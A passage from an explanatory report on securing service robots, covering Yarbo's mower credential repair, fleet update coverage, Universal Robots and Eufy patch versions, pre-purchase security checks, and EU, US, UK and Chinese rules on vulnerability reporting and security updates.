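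Yarbo's *Hotfix Update* bundled the correction with important security fixes, a change to the automatic lights and a Lithuanian translation of the app. An owner whose garden was damaged by one update has good reason to delay the next. Security fixes should therefore be released separately, so that owners don't have to accept new features to get them.

Phone apps can complicate a staged rollout because they update at a different time from the robots. Yarbo warned in *Upcoming Update* that owners with the new app and the old firmware might temporarily lose some features. Losing a mowing schedule for a while may be tolerable, but the stop command has to work with every version still in use.

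### Replacing a shared credential

An update can repair the software but leave a stolen copy of a shared credential working. The maker should issue a new credential to each robot, confirm that the robot is using it, and only then revoke the old one.

The first step is difficult because a thief who holds the shared credential can also request a new one under any serial number. The server needs separate evidence that a request comes from robot 0417, ideally a key that the factory put in the robot's security chip. Without such a key, the server can prompt the owner to press a button on the robot. It can also allow only one request per serial number and raise an alarm at the second. If the thief's request arrives first, the real robot's request sets off the alarm.

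The robot should generate the new secret key itself, so that the key never crosses the network, and keep the old credential until the new one works. The server should confirm the update only after the robot has restarted and logged in with its new credential, not when the download finishes, because a robot that has saved the credential only in memory will lose it when someone switches it off.

Suppose that after two weeks 9,200 of 10,000 robots have logged in with their own credentials and 800 have not.

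| What the maker does with the old credential | Who is locked out | Who stays exposed through it |
|---|---|---|
| Revokes it before issuing new ones | All 10,000 | Nobody |
| Revokes it after two weeks | The 800 | Nobody |
| Limits it after two weeks to fetching the update and requesting a new credential | The 800, until they update | The 800, if a thief can pass the check for new credentials |
| Never revokes it | Nobody | The 800, or all 10,000 if the broker still accepts it for any robot |

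Revoking the old credential before the robots have a new one shuts out the thief at once, but someone then has to visit all 10,000 robots. Leaving the old credential in place causes no noticeable trouble, which is probably why makers do it.

Limiting the old credential is usually the best choice. The 800 robots can still update themselves when their owners switch them on, and in the meantime nobody can use the credential to drive a robot or read its data. The maker should announce a date for ending this remaining access. If attackers are already using the credential to move robots, the maker should impose the limit immediately, before issuing new credentials, even though the fleet will stand still until it has updated.

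### How far Yarbo's repair got

Yarbo had to send its robots new software and replace their shared credentials at the same time. Its statement of 8 May 2026 listed finished work separately from work in progress, and two undated follow-ups then moved items from one list to the other.

| Notice | Finished, according to Yarbo | Still promised |
|---|---|---|
| Yarbo, 8 May | Support tunnels temporarily off, root passwords reset, some open status pages closed or restricted | A credential for each robot, limits on broker topics, support access that the owner approves |
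| Yarbo, first follow-up | Old root and tunnel credentials revoked, fixed logins gone from new versions of the app | Credentials for each robot that Yarbo can replace one at a time |
| Yarbo, second follow-up | A certificate for each robot, short-lived broker logins, topic permissions by owner | Nothing specific |

The design in the second follow-up is sound. Each robot uses its own certificate to obtain a temporary login, and the broker lets robots and owners reach only the machines they are authorized to access. The design applies to robots with firmware 3.13.11 and to version 3.18.6 of the app.

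The notice does not explain what happens to robots with older firmware, which have only the shared login. Either the broker now rejects that login and those robots can't connect, or it still accepts it and a stolen copy would work too. Yarbo wrote that it had removed the shared login from the firmware, but not that the broker had stopped accepting it. An owner whose robot has been switched off since April could find out by turning it on and seeing whether it connects before it updates.

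The tunnel's status is also unclear. AHA! had asked Yarbo to remove the hidden service from the robots and to make sure updates and factory resets removed any remnants. Yarbo's server changes block the known route, but neither follow-up tells owners that the service is gone or that the promised optional tunnel has replaced it.

There is little outside confirmation of the fix. Hollister (2026), in *Here is Yarbo's promise to fix the robot mower*, reports that on 8 May Andreas Makris had not yet been able to check whether he could still gain access. Makris does not appear to have published a result since, and Kaspersky could not settle the question in July.

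The official record is also unhelpful because it was probably out of date on 11 June, when CISA still listed every version of Yarbo's cloud service as affected and the May server update as pending.

CISA also gives 3.17.4 as the first safe version of the app. According to its release notes, Yarbo had scheduled that version's release to begin on 21 January, about two months before Makris began examining the app. The shared login may already have been removed by then, but Yarbo names 3.18.6 in its account of the repair, so owners would be wise to go by the later version.

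### Robots the update misses

Some robots miss an update because they are switched off or offline. A mower may spend the winter in a shed, and Yarbo assured owners that taking their robots offline for safety would not affect the warranty. Such a robot still has the old flaw when it reconnects. The maker can program any robot that has been offline for more than a month to stay parked and contact only the update server until it has installed the current version.

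The maker can usually reach a resold robot over the network but may not be able to contact its new owner, because its emails go to whoever registered the machine first. A warning on the robot's screen or through its speaker reaches the person using it, and so does a notice through shops and repairers. Fleet operators have a similar problem when they move a robot to another site and leave the old site's manager on the contact list.

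The maker may have no update to send for a model it no longer supports. It can still protect these robots by blocking the vulnerable function on the server, but customers then lose features they paid for. Server-side blocking doesn't work if the flaw can be exploited from nearby, so the operator has to put the robot on an isolated network or retire it.

Owners sometimes have to install the update themselves. Universal Robots, a Danish maker of factory robot arms, puts its software on a support site for customers to download. In May 2026 it disclosed CVE-2026-8153, a flaw in the Dashboard Server, an interface through which other machines can control an arm's programs. Anyone who could reach the interface over the network could run commands on the robot's operating system without logging in. Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8 and recommends updating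 to version 5.25.1 as soon as possible.

A factory may not want to stop production for an update, or may have to repeat its safety checks afterwards. Universal Robots therefore lists measures that take minutes, such as turning off the Dashboard Server if nothing uses it, or restricting it to trusted computers. Robots with the Dashboard Server already off are not at risk. The company adds that firewalls normally keep its arms off the public internet. This is true of most factories, but it does not stop an intruder who is already on the local network.

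CISA's *Universal Robots Polyscope 5* (2026) followed on 14 May and describes the arms as in use worldwide. GCVE's *Command injection in Dashboard Server interface* (2026) gives a forecasting model's estimate from 12 October of about a 3% chance that someone would exploit the flaw within the next 30 days, higher than for roughly 87% of known flaws. This estimate supports applying the quick measures now and scheduling the update for the next planned stop.

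Infected robots are the hardest to find, because an intruder with root access can disable the update program and still make the robot report the new version number. The server can check the robot's software through the security chip, which records a fingerprint of each piece of software during startup and, on request, signs the fingerprints together with a random number from the server. A robot that reports the new version but can't produce the matching signed fingerprints needs a visit.

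Even a genuine update may not remove the intruder, because it normally doesn't change the partition that holds maps, Wi-Fi details and settings, where a planted startup command can survive. After a compromise, the update should rebuild the settings from a clean template and keep only the data it can check, such as the map and the network name. It also has to fix the original flaw before the robot returns to work, because a nearby infected robot may be able to reach it, as Laflamme's test with two G1s suggests.

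### When someone has to visit

A technician has to reinstall a robot's software by hand if there is evidence that an intruder had root access, or if the robot no longer starts well enough to download anything. Every robot in the fleet needs this if attackers have stolen the maker's only signing key, or enough root keys to replace the other keys.

The technician first copies the robot's storage in case investigators need it, then starts the robot from a trusted USB drive, erases the storage, and installs signed software on the main computer, the motor controllers and the dock. The robot then generates a new secret key, and the maker issues a new certificate and revokes the old one. Maps should come from a server backup that predates the break-in, because files on the robot may have been part of the attack. The site's Wi-Fi password has to change, since the intruder could read it.

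If an update leaves 150 robots at 40 sites needing a visit, two technicians who each cover four sites a day will take five working days. They should start where an intruder could do the most harm, so the maker needs to know where its robots are. Sims reports that Makris found 12 Yarbo robots within 3 kilometres of a major nuclear power plant.

A recall, in which robots go back to the maker, is necessary when the repair needs parts or equipment that a technician can't carry. Examples include a flaw in the processor's first startup program, and an emergency stop that only sends a request to the software and needs new wiring to be safe. The maker should tell owners to switch these robots off in the meantime, and should pay for the return, or many owners will keep using them.

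### Counting the updated robots

A maker's report that it has sent out an update may not mean that every robot has installed it. In January 2026, Ecovacs fixed a flaw in its X8 Pro Omni vacuum that let Wi-Fi settings carry hidden commands. ECOVACS's *Security Announcement* (2026) reports that the company had pushed the update to "all active users" and that users can complete the fix by performing the update. "Pushed" therefore seems to mean "offered", and "active" leaves out every vacuum that was switched off.

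Suppose a maker has sold 10,000 robots and knows that owners have scrapped 400. Of the remaining 9,600, 8,600 have connected to the maker's servers in the past 30 days. All of these were offered the update, and 7,900 have installed it and passed the health check. The maker could truthfully claim to have reached 100% of active robots, but only 92% of active robots, and 82% of all those that may still be in use, have the repair.

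An honest notice would give the date and the counts, for example that on 1 June 7,900 of 9,600 robots had the repair, 700 had connected but not installed it, and 1,000 had not connected for a month. The maker should also state how it knows which robots have the repair, because a version number reported by the robot is weaker evidence than a signature from its security chip. It should give the figures for each model, since an overall repair rate of 82% could hide a rate of 30% for an older model.

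The count is also wrong if the maker or the authorities name the wrong version. On 8 May 2026, MITRE's *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) gave 5.21.1 as the first safe version for Universal Robots' arms. Three days later the record changed to 5.25.1. A factory whose inventory software used the first number would have wrongly counted arms running 5.21.1, or any later version before 5.25.1, as safe.

CISA made a similar mistake with a flaw that let attackers run commands on two Eufy vacuums. In September it told owners of both models to install version 1.6.4 or later. On 27 October it corrected this to 1.4.6 for the Omni C20 and 3.1.36 for the Omni X10 Pro, according to 日本時事新聞's *ロボット掃除機「Eufy」2機種に欠陥 米CISAが修正版の番号を訂正* (2026). Under the first advice, an X10 Pro with version 3.0 would have counted as patched although it was still vulnerable, and a repaired C20 with version 1.4.6 would have counted as unpatched.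 Operators should take the version number from the maker's own notice where there is one, and check it again a few weeks later.

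## Testing a fleet and meeting legal requirements

Yarbo, SharkNinja and DJI announced that they had repaired their robots, but outsiders could confirm only part of what they announced. Customers have the most leverage before they sign a contract, so they should ask for proof then. EU law will soon require makers to keep much of this proof, but mostly for the authorities.

### Checks before buying

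| Check | Proof to ask for | Answer that should stop the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Remote paths | A list of every way to reach the robot, including support tunnels, Bluetooth and update servers, and who holds each credential | The router log shows a connection that isn't on the list |
| Separation of customers | The two-robot test, with the buyer watching | One customer's credential works on another's robot |
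| Independent test | The full report, including the retest after repairs | Only a certificate or a one-page summary |
| Service access | A technician's login that expires during the demonstration | One password opens two robots |
| Emergency stop | The raised-wheel test | A wheel turns |
| Logs | The server's entries for a staged login and setting change | The maker can't tell who logged in |
| Revocation | A timed demonstration on one robot | Revoking one robot's credential would cut off others |
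| Response plan | Notes from a rehearsal in the past year | Nobody has rehearsed it, or nobody answers the night number |
| Update coverage | Counts for each model, including robots that have stopped connecting | A percentage of "active" robots and nothing else |
| Support end date | A month and year in the contract | A date before the lease or the robot's expected life ends |
| Vulnerability contact | A person's reply to a test message | The message bounces, or the policy demands silence with no time limit |

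A useful test report lists the testers, the dates, the firmware and app versions, and the access the testers had. Testers who had only one account can't have run the two-robot test. If a report has no findings, the maker probably set a narrow scope. The maker can reasonably black out the method for exploiting an unfixed flaw, as long as the severity and planned repair date stay visible.

To time a revocation, the maker cancels a spare robot's certificate while the robot is connected. The buyer notes when the broker drops the connection, when it refuses a new one, and whether servers in other regions also refuse the robot. Many brokers check certificates only during the handshake, so a robot that never disconnects may keep its access for days. If robots use their certificates to obtain temporary logins, as Yarbo's now do, a thief keeps access until the login expires, or longer if the broker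 doesn't close the connection then. For robots that move among people, the whole process should take minutes.

Rehearsing the response plan takes an hour or two. Someone who didn't write the plan announces, at an inconvenient time, that a stranger has used a technician's account. Staff then work through the first-day steps with a spare robot. The notes should record the time of each step and what went wrong.

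The number of robots an inspector has to test depends on the fault. Comparing two robots is enough to reveal a shared built-in key, but installation mistakes are scattered across the fleet. If installers left an old password on 5% of a large fleet, the inspector has to test 59 randomly chosen robots to have a 95% chance of finding at least one with that password, according to the formula used for staged rollouts. If they left it on 1%, the number is 299, so it is better to have a script try the old password on every robot.

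A café with a single robot has little power to demand a rehearsal, but it can still write to the vulnerability contact, read its router log and refuse a robot with no stated support end date. A restaurant chain can put the whole list in its contract.

### Reporting attacks under EU law

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) has required makers that sell in the EU to report when an attacker uses a flaw in a product and when a severe incident affects a product's security. The Act covers robots, their apps and any server functions from the maker that a robot needs to do its job, so it applies to faults like the missing ownership check on Pudu's servers.

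| Report | Exploited flaw | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available | Within a month of the fuller notification |

The maker files each report once, on a platform shared by the national incident-response teams and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The maker must also tell affected users and explain what they can do. If it is slow, the national team may tell them instead.

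According to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*, the European Commission's guidance treats a maker as aware of an event once the maker is reasonably certain that it happened. The maker may assess the evidence first but must do so quickly. In the earlier example, someone used account T88 while its owner slept, and a phone call to the technician would make the maker reasonably certain. If the call ended at 03:00 on a Monday, the early warning would be due by 03:00 on Tuesday, perhaps before anyone knew the cause.

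A flaw that no attacker has used doesn't trigger the reporting duty. The 2024 intrusions into Ecovacs vacuums would have triggered it, but the Shark flaw probably wouldn't, since there is no public evidence that anyone misused it. A maker with poor logs may never become aware of an attack and so never have to report it.

Critics object to collecting the reports in one place. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), from the independent legal guide cyberresilienceact.eu, describes the result as a constantly updated register of dangerous unfixed flaws and a tempting target. The risk is real but limited, because the early warning can be little more than a list of countries and the 72-hour notification requires only the general nature of the flaw. In exceptional cases, a national team can also delay sharing a report with its counterparts,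 according to Hunton's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Reporting Obligations Take Effect for Manufacturers*.

### Security updates from December 2027

The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Makers will then have to repair flaws without delay and supply free security updates throughout a support period. A maker and a business customer can agree otherwise only for a tailor-made product.

The support period must reflect how long people can expect to use the product, and must be at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter. A maker would therefore struggle to justify five years of support for a restaurant robot likely to work for ten. The maker must also keep its reasoning on file.

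Several of the Act's smaller duties address problems that owners have already had. Makers must separate security updates from new features where technically possible, which Yarbo did not do with its hotfix. Each update must remain available for at least ten years, or until support ends if that is later, so a mower stored for three winters can still get it. Buyers must be able to see, at the time of purchase, the month and year when support ends. A maker that is about to close must warn its users, but the Act does not require it to give them a way to keep their robots running.

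Robots that reach the EU market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from all these duties except reporting attacks, unless the maker later modifies them substantially. Someone buying a fleet in 2027 should therefore write the update duty into the contract. The Act explicitly allows buyers to set stricter requirements than its own.

Most robot makers will judge their own compliance. They compile a technical file that includes test reports, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. Connected toys that talk or film face a stricter procedure, which may apply to robots like the Eiliko. Authorities can demand the file, but customers have no such right. Inspectors may buy products under a cover identity, so they could run the two-robot test without the maker's knowledge. Companies that break the main rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

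### Machinery rules and the changes of 2026

The EU's new Machinery Regulation aims to prevent injuries. It applies from 20 January 2027 with no transition period, according to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026). Makers will have to design against misuse by malicious outsiders as well as careless users.

The main security rule is section 1.1.9 of Annex III, "Protection against corruption", in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). Connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazardous situation. The maker must identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them against accidental and deliberate changes. The machine must be able to show which safety software it is running, and it must collect evidence of any intervention in its software or settings, authorised or not. Such evidence might have shown who disabled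 the protective zones on the MiR robot described earlier.

Section 1.2.1 also requires a log of interventions and of the safety software installed after the sale. The machine must be able to keep these entries for five years after each installation. Their legal purpose is to prove compliance to the authorities, so an operator who wants them after an accident needs a contractual right to a copy.

None of the amendments that took effect in 2026 moved these dates. In September, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (The Brussels Times) said that the reporting duty had begun on schedule and that the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties were still due in December 2027.

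An amendment in force since 27 July postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in machinery to 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* instead reports that lawmakers took machinery out of the directly applicable high-risk rules, and that the Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent ones into the Machinery Regulation. On either account, a maker whose delivery robot uses AI to detect pedestrians has no high-risk duties under the AI Act before August 2028. However, the Machinery Regulation itself requires outside certification if a safety function relies on machine learning that keeps changing in use.

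Another proposal would let companies report cyber incidents under several EU laws through a single entry point, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. An industry submission in the lobby register of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, supports the idea but recommends including reports under the Cyber Resilience Act.

### The United States

No general American law sets a minimum period of security updates for service robots. Since 2020, California has required makers of connected devices to include reasonable security features. For devices that people can log in to from outside the local network, a different password on each device meets this requirement.

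The main federal measure restricts sales. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorize most electronic devices before they can be sold, added foreign-produced mobile robots to its list of equipment that threatens national security. The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) bars new models from authorization unless the Department of War exempts them.

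The FCC's restriction on new foreign-produced robots covers those that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) with their dock, sense their surroundings and have a reasonably fast data connection, according to The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026). These include vacuums and lawn mowers, according to National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*. "Foreign-produced" describes the robot, not the company, so even American firms have needed exemptions.

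US agencies justified the restriction by citing three published findings: remote access to thousands of home robots, Unitree's UniPwn flaw and the tunnel in Unitree's Go1. The restriction depends on where a company produces its robots and involves no test for such faults. An American-made robot with a shared password could still go on sale, and so could any foreign model the FCC had already authorized.

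The agencies' best argument is that a technical test can't settle whom to trust. Even a perfectly secure robot accepts software from its maker, and a hostile government could pressure that maker. But the exemptions suggest that the policy also serves industrial aims. Applicants have to describe their ownership and supply chains and submit a plan to move production to the United States, according to Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers*. Sweden's Husqvarna received the first exemption on 9 September, for its mowers. By late October there were seven, including one for a floor cleaner from California's Matic Robots, according to Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026). Buyers shouldn't treat an exemption as proof that a robot is secure.

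Under the FCC's own rules, the listing would have blocked software changes to models already on sale, including security fixes. The FCC's *Waiver of Prohibitions on Certain Class I and Class II Permissive Changes* (2026), issued the same day as the listing, therefore allows updates until at least 1 January 2029. Permanent rules for these older models were still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). An American operator who plans to use a foreign robot into the 2030s should ask the maker what happens to updates if the waiver ends.

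### The United Kingdom and China

Rules under Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act have applied to consumer devices since April 2024. Makers must publish a way to report flaws and state how long they will provide security updates, but the law sets no minimum period. Each product needs a unique password or one that the user chooses. A maker may derive passwords from serial numbers only with a sound cryptographic method, which rules out the unsafe formula described earlier.

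These rules cover home vacuums and mowers but generally not robots sold only to businesses. The ban on shared passwords would probably not have covered Unitree's shared Bluetooth keys, because cryptographic keys don't count as passwords under the rule. On 25 February 2026, the British government published its response to a consultation on the EU's new machinery regulation, which Gowling WLG expects to lead to significant changes.

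China's reporting duty is broader than the EU's. Under rules in force since September 2021, a maker of network products must report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it, even if no attacker has used it. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before a fix exists, and may not give unpublished details to foreigners other than the product's maker. China's Cybersecurity Law also requires security maintenance for the period the maker has promised or agreed with the customer.

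A Chinese ministry may learn of an unfixed flaw in a Chinese robot long before the people abroad who own or live with it. Critics have the same concern about the EU's register, but in China the public has less control over how officials use the reports.

### What standards add

IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for securing industrial control systems. Part 4-1 covers how a maker develops products and handles flaws, part 4-2 the technical requirements for components, and part 2-1 the operator's security work. The series defines four security levels. Level 1 protects against accidental misuse, level 2 against deliberate attacks by simple means, level 3 against skilled attackers, and level 4 against skilled attackers with extensive resources.

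The series also separates the security level a component can reach from the level an installed system achieves. A laboratory can certify the first without visiting any customer. If an installer then gives 60 restaurants the same administrator password, the certificate remains valid, but a dishonest waiter who learns the password can get administrator access to the robots in all 60. A buyer should check which part of the series, security level and firmware version a certificate covers, and whether it includes the maker's servers.

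ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, has two parts, one for the robot and one for its installation. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements for cases where an attack could make a robot unsafe. The standard suits Universal Robots' factory arms but not a robot that carries plates among customers. ISO 13482, written for personal care robots, is a closer match for a serving robot, so a restaurant should be wary of a supplier that offers an ISO 10218 certificate as proof that one is safe.

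### Fixed measures or outcomes

The Cyber Resilience Act mostly requires outcomes, such as protection against unauthorized access, and lets manufacturers choose how to achieve them according to the risk. One argument for this approach is that a law naming today's cryptographic algorithms would slow the move to post-quantum ones. Another is that products differ too much for detailed common rules, since rules written for a talking toy would suit a patrol robot badly.

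Critics argue that a maker can always call its own protection "appropriate", especially when it signs its own declaration of compliance. Britain's password rule is much less open to argument, because an inspector can check it in an afternoon by comparing two robots.

The known flaws don't fully support either side. DJI's vacuums would have met a law requiring encryption, since they used TLS, and Shark's would have met one requiring a separate certificate for each robot. Both makers would have failed a rule that one customer's credential must not reach another customer's robot. That rule sets an outcome, but an inspector can test it. Lawmakers could make a handful of such tests binding and leave the engineering to makers.

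Cost is harder to settle. If supporting one model takes a security engineer at €80,000 a year for five years, the total of €400,000 adds €40 to the price of each robot for a maker that sells 10,000, but €800 for one that sells 500. Small firms may leave the market, and their customers would then have fewer makers to choose from and might get no updates. ERT (2026), which represents the heads of large European companies, also calls some of the Act's obligations disproportionate, though large companies are best able to pay.

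The Act exempts small firms from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline and requires national teams to offer them help with reporting. It doesn't exempt them from the duty to supply updates, which is defensible because a small maker's faults can harm just as many people, as Energize Lab's talking robots showed. The most valuable protections are also among the cheapest. A small maker can rent a cloud service that issues a certificate to each robot, and the ownership check takes a few lines of code if developers include it from the start.
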